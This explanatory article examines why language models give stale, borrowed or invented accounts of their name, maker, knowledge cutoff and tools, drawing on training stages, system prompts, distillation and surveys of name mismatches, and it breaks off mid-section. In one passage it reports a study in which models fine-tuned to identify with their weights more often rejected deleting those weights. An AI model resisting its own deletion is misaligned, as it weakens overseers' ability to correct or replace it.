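# Stale and borrowed self-knowledge in language models after updates and distillation

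## How a language model comes to describe itself

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. The best-known models are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and dozens of other developers offer their own. People ask these programs what they are called, who made them, how recent their knowledge is and which tools they can use. A model's answers to such questions make up its self-description.

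Language models often describe themselves incorrectly. In *some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey of 102 models, Kimi K2.5 responded to "hi" by introducing itself as Claude from Anthropic. Kimi is made by Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, and no instruction had told the model to play Claude. Other self-descriptions are outdated. A model may say it can't search the web even after its operator has connected a search tool, because the previous version couldn't.

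Such mistakes are possible because no part of a network's weights is reserved for a name, a date or a list of tools. The weights are billions of numbers adjusted by training, which the model uses to turn its input into a probability for each possible next piece of text. The file that stores them has a name, and the developer keeps records of what went into the training, but the network receives neither as input. The model uses the same arithmetic to answer a question about its maker as it does for a question about the capital of Peru. Whether the answer is correct depends on what the training and the current conversation supply.

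### From text prediction to an assistant

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training. The developer gathers an enormous body of text, such as web pages, books and computer code, and splits it into tokens, which are pieces about the size of a word. The developer then repeatedly adjusts the network's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. The resulting network is the base model.

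The proportions are public for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which released the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, then 50 to 100 billion more for handling long documents. For the larger of the two models, these stages took about 47 days and everything afterwards took about nine.

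A base model only continues documents. Given a question, it may write another question, because questions often follow questions in its training text (Šekrst, 2026, *Who Put the I in AI?*). To use it as a crude assistant, developers usually give it a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model writes the Assistant's next lines (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). If the user in the dialogue asks for a name, the model writes one that an AI assistant would plausibly give in such a document. Its training text contains many such names, but probably not its own, because the developer usually collects that text before the model is released and people write about it.

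Post-training turns the base model into a dependable assistant. It generally begins with supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but now on selected dialogues in which an assistant answers well. This stage uses far less text than pretraining. Šekrst gives the example of 0.6 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion in pretraining.

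The next stage is preference training, in which people compare two candidate answers and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the marked pairs. Many developers add another round of reinforcement learning for tasks with checkable answers. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that this round replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, so a program can check, for instance, whether a sum is right.

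All of these steps reward the text a model produces. If a developer prefers the answer "I am Olmo" to "I am ChatGPT", training changes the weights until the preferred answer is likely, and the same procedure would teach the model a false name just as well. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training refines one persona, a character with its own name and habits, out of the many that the base model can already write.

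### The chat template and the system prompt

A chat template is a fixed layout that turns the separate messages in a chat into the single sequence of tokens the network receives. Special markers show where each message starts and ends and whether it came from the operator, the user, the assistant or a tool. Post-training dialogues use the same layout, so the markers become a cue for the habits that post-training instilled. When Šekrst gave small post-trained models their tasks without the template, most of their trained way of describing themselves disappeared.

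The system prompt is text that the operator places before the user's first message, and it can contain much of a model's self-description. OpenAI's guide to "harmony", the template for its downloadable gpt-oss models, recommends an opening message with an identity, a knowledge cutoff, the current date and any built-in tools. The identity line reads "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI", and the guide tells programmers to leave it unchanged and put any other identity in a separate, later message. So a gpt-oss model that calls itself ChatGPT is doing what OpenAI intended, although ChatGPT is the name of a different product.

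Users rarely see the system prompt, and companies that run models for others sometimes add one without mentioning it. The added text raises the input token count. A larger survey of model names, *who do llms self identify as*, sent short messages such as "hi" to models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosting companies, and looked for more input tokens than the message and its template could account for. For 58 of the 238 models, every host altered the input. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) found the same sign in billing, where a one-line question is billed as 1,247 input tokens with Grok 4.7 and 12 with GPT-4o. Billed tokens can leave out some added text, since five models in that study gave the current date without any billed text that could have contained it.

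Hidden text of this kind may explain why a model can identify itself consistently in one setting but not in another. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o consistently corrected experimenters who asked which version of Claude it was. An ostensibly identical model, reached through the API (the interface for programmers), gave confused answers to the same question. A system prompt in only one of the two settings would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in weights, which is possible because the models may not have been identical.

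### Distillation and LoRA

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its simplest form, the developer sends the teacher many prompts, saves the answers and uses them for supervised fine-tuning of the student. This requires only ordinary customer access to the teacher. If some of the saved answers contain the teacher's name, the student learns to produce that name.

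The other form of distillation trains the student to match the probabilities $p_T$ that the teacher assigns to every token in its vocabulary at each position in a text. If $p_S$ is the student's probabilities, training on text lowers $-\log p_S(y)$, where $y$ is the one token that the teacher wrote, while training on probabilities lowers $-\sum_v p_T(v)\log p_S(v)$, summed over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Training on probabilities needs far more access to the teacher than commercial services normally sell, and in the basic version the two models must share a vocabulary, so it is mostly a method for developers who own both models or work with downloadable weights.

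The difference matters when a developer tries to filter out names. A saved answer might contain the words "my makers are a team of engineers", which name no company. But the teacher may have given its own company's name a high probability at the position after "are", and a student that learns from the full list of probabilities would pick this up. Filtering the text removes only explicit mentions, so a developer who distils from probabilities would have to filter the lists as well.

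LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way to fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources. Most of a network's weights are in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry in a matrix $W$, whereas LoRA leaves $W$ fixed and learns a small addition. The model then computes with $W + BA$ (often with a constant in front of $BA$), where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. The narrow dimension is the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers; at rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536, or 0.4 per cent of that. The addition fits in a small separate file. An operator can merge it into the weights permanently or remove it to restore the old model, including its old self-description.

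### Four sources of a self-description

A user who asks "What is your knowledge cutoff?" wants to know when the model's training text ends. The date in the model's reply can come from four sources.

One source is the text about AI systems in the model's pretraining data, which mentions some systems far more than others. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, an experiment on how names pass between models, counts 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT in the pretraining text of Olmo 3 and 65,831 of DeepSeek, a Chinese rival. If, hypothetically, thousands of web pages quoted an early ChatGPT giving September 2021 as its training cutoff, a new model with no better information might give the same date because such sentences usually end that way in its training data.

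Models also learn to describe themselves from identity data, which are examples that a developer writes into post-training to teach a model its name, its maker and other facts about itself. A few examples can be enough. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 model, learned who had made it from 220 prompts in a collection of about 940,000. The model overgeneralized, and sometimes credits Ai2 with other companies' models. Similarly, if a developer adds fifty dialogues in which the assistant gives its training cutoff as "June 2025", the model will tend to give that date whether or not its training text ended then.

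The date can also appear in the system prompt or elsewhere in the model's context, such as in a document the user has pasted in, so that the model only has to copy it. The harmony message for gpt-oss contains the line "Knowledge cutoff: 2024-06", which matches the date in *gpt-oss*, OpenAI's own description of the models. The default system prompt in Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 Think* gives the name Olmo, the maker Ai2 and a cutoff of December 2024.

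A model can also infer something about itself from its own behaviour. For example, a model with no date to copy might write out what it can recall and find plenty about the summer of 2024, a little about the winter and nothing later. It could reasonably answer "probably late 2024". The inference need not be explicit, and it can be wrong. In the experiment that counted the ChatGPT mentions, the researchers collected answers that GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 had given to everyday questions, removed every example that named a model or a company, and fine-tuned models on the rest with LoRA. Many of the tuned models still began to call themselves GPT or Claude. The researchers' explanation is that pretraining had already linked a certain style of writing with a certain name. A model might acquire a cutoff date in the same way, if it associated that name with a date.

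Testers cannot tell from a reply alone which source it came from. An Olmo model that answers "December 2024" could be copying a line or giving an answer it was trained to give. Testers can remove the system prompt, as the name surveys do, but the other three sources remain mixed together in the weights.

### What an update changes

"Update" covers several different operations, and most of them leave part of the self-description where it was.

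| What changes | Pretraining text | Identity data | System prompt | Behaviour to infer from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New base model | Changes | Developer must teach it again, and may reuse old examples | Changes only if the operator edits it | Changes |
| Fine-tuning of the existing weights, with or without LoRA | Stays | Changes only if the new examples cover it | Changes only if the operator edits it | Changes |
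| Tools | Stays | Stays | Changes if the operator lists the tools there | Changes once the model uses them |
| System prompt | Stays | Stays | Changes | May change, for instance if the prompt sets a style |
| Product name | Stays | Stays | Changes only if the operator edits it | Stays |

The system prompt is by far the easiest of these to correct, because an operator can quickly rewrite it without changing the weights. Ai2 learned this while building Olmo 3. The training template for the smaller Think model, which reasons at length before answering, included the Olmo identity. The developers left the identity out of the larger model's template because a system prompt was easier to fix when it came time for a public demonstration. By then, according to *Olmo 3 & Olmo Hybrid*, they could not afford to retrain the smaller model. Their later templates omit the identity during training and add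 it as a system prompt on release.

Mismatches between a model's weights and its set-up arise most easily with tools. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to use a web browser and run Python code, but whether either tool is available depends on whoever is running the model. Connecting or disconnecting a browser does not change the weights. If the operator does not mention the change in the prompt, the model bases its account of its tools on what was usual in training.

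A service may run a different model from the one it advertises. Parikh checked 96 services on OpenRouter that offered 13 downloadable models, and 92 of the services matched the model on the label. One service sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was running Google's Gemma 4, and the token counts it billed matched Gemma 4's on every message. When asked its name, it correctly answered Gemma 4, but a customer who trusted the label would have thought the model had misidentified itself.

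## What makes a self-description true, stale, borrowed or invented

A self-description is true if it fits the answering system at the time it answers. A false self-description is stale if it was true of an earlier version or set-up of the same system, such as a denial of web search from a model that has since gained it. It is borrowed if it is true of another model and the answering model learned it from text by or about that model, as when a network trained on Claude's saved answers introduces itself as Claude. It is invented if it is not true of any system the text could have come from, for example if a model gives a version number that no developer has ever used.

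The condition about learning excludes coincidences. If a model guesses that its knowledge ends in April 2024, and an unrelated model has that cutoff, the guess is still invented, because nothing connects it with the other model. Each claim in an answer needs its own label, because an answer such as "I'm ChatGPT, and my knowledge ends in May" may combine a borrowed name with an invented date.

### Truth and tracking

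Suppose a developer trains a model named M2 to answer "I am M2". The developer then trains the same weights further on mathematics, with no new identity data, and releases the result as M3. The model will probably still answer "I am M2". A self-description tracks a fact if it would change when the fact changed. This answer never tracked the model's version, even while it was true.

An answer can also be false even though it tracks a fact. Suppose a model estimates its cutoff from what it can recall and is always about six months early, because its training text contains little about the last few months. A successor trained on newer text would give a later date, so a user who knew about the error could add six months to get the right answer, but could not correct "I am M2" in a similar way.

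Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls these two properties accuracy and grounding. In Lindsey's example of an accurate but ungrounded report, a model correctly calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts the same test for grounding, which is that a change in the property being reported would have to change the report.

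Lindsey ran this test on Claude models. He recorded the internal activity produced by a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added that activity to the network while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. So a self-report can depend on the state it describes, but in these models it usually didn't.

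Introspection requires more than tracking. Lindsey also requires that the influence stay inside the network, so a model that works out its own state by rereading its earlier answers doesn't qualify. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) accept a minimal case of introspection, in which a model correctly infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks the next token. They don't accept a model's account of how it produced a piece of creative writing as introspection. How a model gets its answer matters much less when it is giving its name or listing its tools. A model that reads its tools from the system prompt isn't introspecting, but its answer changes when the list does.

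### Šekrst's conditions for evidence

Nobody can learn a fact from an answer that doesn't track it. Šekrst's work on machine self-report, which deals with claims about consciousness, develops this into two conditions that a statement must meet to count as evidence about the machine that produced it.

The reference condition requires the "I" in the statement to refer to the system producing it. It comes from 1979 work by the philosophers John Perry and David Lewis on beliefs about oneself. In Perry's example, a shopper knows that someone with a torn sack of sugar is making a mess but doesn't realize that he is that person. Similarly, a language model called M3 might be trained on text that gives M3's release date, maker and abilities, and recite these facts without applying any of them to itself.

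The causation condition requires the state to play a part in producing the report. One basis for it is Jennifer Lackey's work on testimony. A person who says it's raining gives you a reason to believe it because the rain is part of why they spoke, while a recording of the same sentence isn't evidence about today's weather. The other basis is Fred Dretske's theory of information, in which a signal carries information about something only if it depends on that thing in a lawful way. Šekrst's test is to hold the prompt fixed, change the state and see whether the report changes, which is the test for tracking applied to an internal state.

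She turns the conditions into requirements that a tester can check. The answer has to stay the same when the question is reframed, even with a false assumption built in, and "I" has to refer to the same system each time. If training has made the wording the model's default, then intervening on some independently identified internal state has to change the report. She gives Lindsey's injection experiment as an example that partly meets this last requirement.

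### Where a model's stock phrases come from

Šekrst traced self-descriptions through published checkpoints, or intermediate versions, of models from two families. She took 34 checkpoints of EleutherAI's 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and two of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia to check whether size mattered. She also took 32 pretraining checkpoints of Ai2's 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The total of 66 pretraining checkpoints excludes the two from the larger Pythia. For OLMo 2, she added three later versions: one after supervised fine-tuning, one after direct preference optimization, and the released model, which had also gone through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

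She fixed forty test items in advance. For some, she measured the probability of particular words. For others, she had the models continue a text, which produced about 90,000 continuations. Ten of the items were statements such as "I am conscious", each presented in five ways: as a plain question, in a story about a chatbot, as a quotation, as a third-person report, and after the sentence "You are a system with no inner life whatsoever."

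She also counted phrases in four collections of training text. "As an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's pretraining text. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a close stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text. The rate rises to 2,664 per billion in the fine-tuning dialogues and 4,907 per billion in the preference data.

Of 42,500 continuations from the smaller Pythia base model, 62 contained a first-person claim to be an AI. Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental. OLMo 2's checkpoints produced 765 such claims in 40,000 continuations, 74 per cent of them in the story about a chatbot. So the OLMo 2 base model could write a character who called itself an AI, but it rarely answered as one. Šekrst had expected the chatbot transcripts in its pretraining text to make the stock denial a habit, but they had not done so after four trillion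 tokens.

The table gives her results for OLMo 2 at each stage, with the chat template and with raw text, except that the base model received only raw text.

| | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls itself an AI, with template | – | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| Calls itself an AI, raw text | 1.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
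| Affirms the statement when asked plainly, with template | – | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Affirms the statement when asked plainly, raw text | 30.0% | 27.2% | 26.0% | 32.4% |
| Denies it after being told it has no inner life, with template | – | 96.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Denies it after being told it has no inner life, raw text | 53.6% | 52.8% | 50.0% | 48.8% |

The models learned the vocabulary during supervised fine-tuning. Šekrst measured how likely they were to complete "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings", out of six candidate words, and found that the probability rose from 0.0013 to 0.25 at this stage. Preference optimization then halved the affirmative answers to plain questions. The last stage lowered them a little further but didn't make the answers stable. When told to ignore its guidelines and say plainly whether it was conscious, the model said yes in 3 of 25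 attempts after supervised fine-tuning and in 19 of 25 on release.

Without the template, affirmations and denials returned to about the base model's level. The models still called themselves an AI about three to four times as often as the base model did, so some effect of the training remained. But raw text is unfamiliar input for a model trained on chats, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the training from that of the format.

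These models have only 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, and Šekrst doesn't claim that the results settle anything about larger ones. She cites DeTure's *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) as evidence that trained denial also occurs in larger models. DeTure tested 115 models, from about 21 billion to more than a trillion parameters, first asking each for a writing prompt it would enjoy and later giving it a survey about its experience. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5 per cent of conversations at the first step and denied having experience in 85 per cent at the second. Most models' denial rates differed less between the two steps, and 84 of the 115 had rates of 25 per cent or lower at both. Because the two steps asked different things, the study is weaker evidence about framing than Šekrst's reworded questions are.

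### What carries over to names, dates and tools

None of Šekrst's forty items is about a model's name, maker or cutoff. To apply her argument to those facts, we have to check each premise separately, and some of them don't hold.

For a self-description to be true of a system, its "I" must still refer to that system. If a model writes "I'm Claude" because its context resembles a transcript of Claude, the "I" may refer to a character in that transcript. In that case, the sentence is poor evidence about the system that produced it.

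The causation condition needs adjusting, because a name isn't a state of the network. The developer chooses the name and teaches it to the model through identity data, so the fact helps produce the answer only through people, and only as long as they maintain that connection. When M2 became M3, nobody taught the model its new name. A training cutoff can also affect the answer through what the network recalls, and a list of tools can affect it through the prompt.

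Her strongest argument against trained denials of consciousness is that the people who rate a model's answers can't see whether it is conscious, so training wouldn't correct the denials if they were false. This argument doesn't apply to names, dates and tools, because a developer can look up the release name, compare the stated cutoff with the training data and call the search tool to see whether it responds. Training can therefore push the model towards true answers on these subjects if someone checks them.

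Šekrst also holds that trained denials are no more admissible than trained affirmations, and most of this also applies to self-descriptions. When a model answers "I am Olmo" because of identity data, the answer is evidence that someone trained it to say so, and it is only as reliable as that person's knowledge and honesty.

Stability under reframing is also useful, but only for testing whether an answer follows suggestions. If the operator disconnects a tool between questions, the model's answer about its tools should change. By her count, "I don't have access" is about seven times as frequent in the fine-tuning dialogues as in Dolma, and fifteen times as frequent in the preference data. A model trained on such text might repeat the phrase even about a tool it can use.

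### What "I" refers to

These definitions all assume that it's clear which system is speaking. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) lists several things a model's "I" could refer to: the architecture with its trained weights, the running process that generated the word, the instance serving one user, or the weights together with the saved state of one conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers takes a view close to the last of these. In the abstract of his Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that people talk to virtual entities bound to conversation threads, rather than to abstract models or hardware.

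Developers have mostly not settled what the assistant is. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's specification defines the assistant only as the participant the user interacts with. Anthropic's specification treats Claude as a character produced by a network that can also produce other characters, and leaves open how Claude and the network are related.

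Hao and Ho found that a small amount of training can change what a model identifies as itself. They fine-tuned five downloadable models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of several self-conceptions, such as "you are your weight file" or "you are this running process". They then told each model about an identical copy running elsewhere and asked whether the copy was itself. Before the training, fewer than 1 per cent of answers were yes. Afterwards, 70 per cent were yes among models trained to identify with their weights, and none were among those trained to identify with the process. The weights-trained models also became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete those weights. The models made all these choices in written scenarios. The results show that developers can train a model to apply "I" consistently to one thing, but not that the resulting self-description is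 correct.

Models can also track who is speaking without knowing a name. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same text in an assistant, user or system message and compared how 25 models represented it. In 13 of them, an internal mark distinguished the assistant's message. Seven of the 13 could also recognize a message as theirs, and no model without the mark could do so. Overwriting the mark in six models eliminated this recognition. These models were recognizing the assistant's position in the chat template, since the text there didn't have to be their own. A model could therefore do this task perfectly and still get the assistant's name wrong.

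When a question concerns a model's name, dates or tools, "you" can refer to the weights, the persona or the product. The topic usually makes clear which is meant, just as listeners understand that "I'm parked outside" refers to a car. A question about a knowledge cutoff is about the weights, a question about style or character is about the persona, and a question about available tools is about the product as the operator has set it up. "Who made you?" is harder to interpret because all three have makers, who may be different people.

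### Cases where the candidates come apart

Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, has two makers, Cursor and Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's downloadable model of 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor continued pretraining it on mostly code, then trained all its weights with reinforcement learning. The launch post in March 2026 didn't mention Kimi, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had built on its model under an authorized commercial partnership.

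If a user asks Composer 2 who made it, the question could be about the product or its weights. "Cursor" is true of the product but leaves out Moonshot, which first trained the weights. "I am Kimi K2.5" would be false of the product and stale as a description of the weights, which were Kimi K2.5 until Cursor changed them. "I am Claude" would be borrowed in either case, and Composer 2 could have inherited it from Kimi K2.5, which sometimes gives that name. "Composer 2, which Cursor built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5" is true of both the product and the weights.

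Whether an answer is stale or borrowed can also depend on whether we judge it as a description of the weights or of the product. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor followed the same recipe for Composer 2.5. If Cursor started again from Moonshot's weights, the weights of Composer 2.5 were never those of Composer 2. A Composer 2.5 that called itself Composer 2 would then be giving a stale answer about the product. The answer would be borrowed as a description of the weights if the model had learned it from Composer 2's output. The same applies whenever a developer trains a new generation from scratch on web text that quotes the old one. Users normally follow a product from one version to the next, so it makes sense to call such answers stale and note separately how the model learned them.

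Suppose a furniture shop runs gpt-oss as its assistant and names it Nora in the system prompt. "I'm Nora" is then true of the persona and the product, not borrowed or invented, because the shop is entitled to name them and naming them is enough to make it true. "The shop trained me" would be false, since OpenAI trained the weights. Stating a knowledge cutoff of January 2027 in the prompt wouldn't change where the training text ends, so a model that repeated that date would be wrong.

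When a service passes a request to a different model, the product and the weights have different names. The service that Parikh caught selling Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick gave an answer that was true of the weights but contradicted the label. If Moonshot's service had passed requests to Claude, as some people have alleged, "I'm Claude" would be true of the weights that produced it, and not borrowed. A service can also change models mid-chat. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares Chalmers's virtual entity to an online shopping cart, which stays the same cart even though machines around the world run it. On that view, the user may still be talking to the same entity after the switch, but its knowledge cutoff has changed.

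The last case is a correct name that the model copies from the system prompt. The answer depends on the prompt, so it stays correct only if the operator keeps the prompt up to date. Šekrst treats this readiness to go along with the prompt as a reason to doubt a model's claims about consciousness, since a model that denies having an inner life just after reading that it has none is probably only complying. For names, the same readiness is useful as long as the prompt is right. But if an operator replaces M2 with M3 and forgets to edit the prompt, M3 will introduce itself as M2, even if its training taught it the new name.

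## Models that give another model's name

A name mismatch is an answer in which a model gives a name or maker other than its official one. Users began reporting mismatches within about a year of ChatGPT's release. In 2023, Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, seemed to agree that OpenAI had made it, and it sent users to an OpenAI page when they asked for its API. Some suspected that iFlytek had relabelled ChatGPT, but the company denied it. Google's Gemini-Pro called itself Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, when users wrote to it in Chinese.

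Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) collected these cases in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, which they describe as the first systematic study of the problem. They wrote 77 questions about identity and put them to 27 models, using Chinese for models from English-speaking countries and English for Chinese models. Another language model classified the answers. Seven of the 27 models made at least one error.

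The study distinguishes six types of error: giving the wrong name, linking to another company's service, claiming abilities the model doesn't have, misdescribing its version or purpose, claiming a tie to another company, and naming the wrong maker. Naming the wrong maker accounted for 63 per cent of the errors. Users had complained most about wrong names and wrong links, but the study found almost none of either. The researchers infer that developers had fixed them after the publicity. By the time of the study, Spark answered every identity question with the same correct introduction.

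The 26 per cent figure is rough. One of the paper's tables adds up to eight affected models instead of seven, and three of the 27 models tested were different sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model that OpenAI never trained as an assistant. The researchers also stopped questioning a model after its first error, so the figure is the share of models that erred at least once and doesn't measure how often each one did.

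### How users react

Li and colleagues also surveyed 208 people, mostly under 31 and about half of them in Asia. The respondents chose the tasks they would use a language model for, then chose again after reading about various faults. They chose 591 uses in total at first. That number fell by 14 per cent after they read about a model that treats 3.11 as greater than 3.8, by 28 per cent after they read about one that answers the same question inconsistently, and by 35 to 41 per cent after they read about the six identity errors.

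When the model gave the wrong name, the number of respondents willing to use it for education fell from 113 to 43, but the number willing to use it for entertainment rose from 65 to 72. About half said they would be disappointed with the developer over such errors, and 29 per cent said their attitude wouldn't change. Thirty per cent thought the model might have plagiarized another, but the researchers reject that explanation for the models they tested.

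The respondents were reacting to written descriptions, so they may have overestimated how much a wrong name would bother them in practice. The questionnaire also lists the two ordinary faults before the identity errors. If everyone answered in that order, respondents could have become stricter as they went along, which could account for some of the larger drop.

### Two larger surveys

In March 2026, *some models don't identify with their official name* tested 102 models with 56 requests each and no system prompt. The requests included greetings, questions such as "What is your name?" in English and Chinese, and "Are you" followed by the model's official name. A program then searched the answers, and any reasoning the model wrote before answering, for the names of other models and companies.

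Of the 102 models, 38 (37 per cent) gave a wrong name at least once. The post's introduction puts the number at 36, but 38 must be right, because the results also list 64 models that always used their official name, and 38 and 64 add up to 102. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate of wrong names, at 77 per cent, followed by Kimi K2.5 at 39 per cent and Step 3.5 Flash at 27 per cent.

A model's confidence in its name doesn't reliably show whether the name is right. Some models got follow-up questions, including what they would think if someone told them their real name. Qwen3.5 Plus, which had said Google made it, corrected itself immediately. Kimi K2.5 was sceptical in one conversation, but in another it admitted that it couldn't inspect its own weights to check. Kimi K2 Thinking said that its identity was a property of its weights and training data, and that persuasion couldn't change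 it.

The larger survey, from mid-2026, checked OpenRouter's hosts for hidden text. The researchers dropped every host that reported more than ten input tokens for "hi", which left 180 models, and ran another ten downloadable models themselves, for a total of 190. They also fixed the host for each model so that OpenRouter couldn't switch hosts partway through.

Each model received eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages and answered each version five times, giving 320 answers per model and 60,800 in all. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, acted as the judge and extracted the name or maker from each answer. An answer counted as a mismatch if it didn't fit the model's official family name.

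About 60 per cent of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in fewer than 1 per cent of its answers. The share across all answers was higher, at about 8 per cent, because a few models made most of the errors. For example, if 76 of the 190 models never gave a wrong name, 84 did so twice each, and 30 did so 156 times each, then 60 per cent of the models would have at least one error. The median model would have two in 320 answers (0.6 per cent), and the total would be 4,848 wrong answers out of 60,800 (8 per cent).

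The share of models with at least one mismatch also depends on how many questions the researchers ask. If a model gives a wrong name with probability $p$ each time, the chance of at least one wrong name in $n$ answers is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.005$, this is 24 per cent for 56 answers and 80 per cent for 320. Real errors cluster in particular languages and questions, so the formula is only approximate. Still, the rise from 26 to 37 to 60 per cent across the three studies isn't evidence that models are getting worse at giving their names.

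Mistakes by the judge could affect the 60 per cent figure as well. If GPT-4o mini marked just 0.3 per cent of correct answers as wrong, about 62 per cent of models that never made an error would appear to have made one. The same mistakes would add only about 0.3 percentage points to the share of wrong answers, so they would affect the 8 per cent figure much less. The researchers published the answers, so others can check the rare cases by hand.

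### Stable and scattered names

Most mismatched answers in the larger survey named ChatGPT or Claude. Models from the same developer tended to make the same mistake. For instance, Kimi models mostly called themselves Claude, and Nvidia's Nemotron models called themselves Qwen or ChatGPT.

Some models nearly always give the same wrong name when they misidentify themselves. When Kimi K2, its September update and Kimi K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude about 95 to 100 per cent of the time. The Instruct versions of Olmo called themselves ChatGPT with similar consistency when they were wrong. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88 per cent of its answers, but it used more than a dozen different names, and the most common one made up less than half of its wrong answers. It seems that Kimi K2.5 has learned a particular other identity and that Perceptron Mk1 has no settled identity.

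More recent results show the same two patterns. The *Data Explorer* from ZenMux, a company that passes requests on to many developers' models, covers 50,700 answers from 48 models in ten languages. ZenMux doesn't explain how it screened for hidden prompts or classified the answers, so its figures deserve less weight than those of the larger survey. In ZenMux's data, 8.2 per cent of answers named another maker, nearly the same rate as in the larger survey. The first three models in this table, which is calculated from ZenMux's rates, produced more than half of these errors.

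| Model | Answers naming a wrong maker | Most common wrong maker | Its share of the wrong makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77% | OpenAI | over 99% |
| LongCat 2.5 preview | 78% | Anthropic | 53% |
| Tencent Hy3 preview | 66% | Anthropic | 44% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Code | 44% | OpenAI | 65% |
| GLM-5.1 | 26% | Google | 97% |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and LongCat misidentify their makers about equally often, but only DeepSeek's errors are stable. LongCat named dozens of makers, including the car company Ford. An answer like Ford is probably invented, because the training text is unlikely to include output from a Ford assistant. An answer naming Anthropic is more likely to be borrowed from another assistant's output.

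A model can also avoid mismatches by not naming anyone, so a low mismatch rate doesn't necessarily mean that it can give its own name. In ZenMux's results, GPT-5.5 gave the right maker in 88 per cent of answers and never gave a wrong one. The three models from inclusionAI almost never named another company, but 70 per cent of their answers were refusals or gave no usable identity.

Sixteen of the 48 models named the right maker every time, including all three Claude 5.5 models, Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Newer models aren't always better at this than the ones they replace. DeepSeek V4 Flash was right in 97 per cent of its answers, but its successor, V4.1 Flash, was right in only 8 per cent.

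### The language of the question

Across the 190 models in the larger survey, wrong names were least common in English and most common in Japanese. Individual models varied much more from language to language. The Qwen2.5 models often gave a wrong name in Korean, Russian and Spanish, but never in Chinese.

Claude Opus 4.8 showed the opposite pattern, giving wrong names only in Chinese. Asked in Chinese which company had developed it, one Claude model answered that it was Tongyi Qianwen, the Chinese name for Qwen, from Alibaba Cloud. In another answer, written in Russian, a Claude model said it was DeepSeek-V3. In *some models don't identify with their official name*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one Chinese question and DeepSeek in reply to another. One possible cause is that Chinese training text mentions different assistants than English training text does.

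In ZenMux's test, Opus 4.8 named the right maker in 67 per cent of answers in simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and in 99 per cent in traditional Chinese, which is common in Taiwan and Hong Kong. When it named the wrong maker, it nearly always named DeepSeek and never Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Asking in Chinese evidently made Opus 4.8 less likely to call itself Claude, but the name it gave instead varied between tests.

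Tencent's Hy3 preview gave its own name correctly 98 per cent of the time in simplified Chinese but only 1 per cent of the time in French. A developer that tested it only in simplified Chinese would have thought it almost always named itself correctly.

Averages over many models are weaker evidence about the effect of language, because they depend on which models are sampled. In ZenMux's results, models were most accurate in simplified Chinese and least accurate in Korean, but 28 of the 48 models come from Chinese developers, who probably test their models' names most thoroughly in Chinese.

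### Suggesting a name

The larger survey also tested whether models would accept a suggested name. In English and Chinese, the researchers asked "Are you X?" with ten real names, including ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen and Llama, but left out the model's own family. They then asked about three made-up names, Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt.

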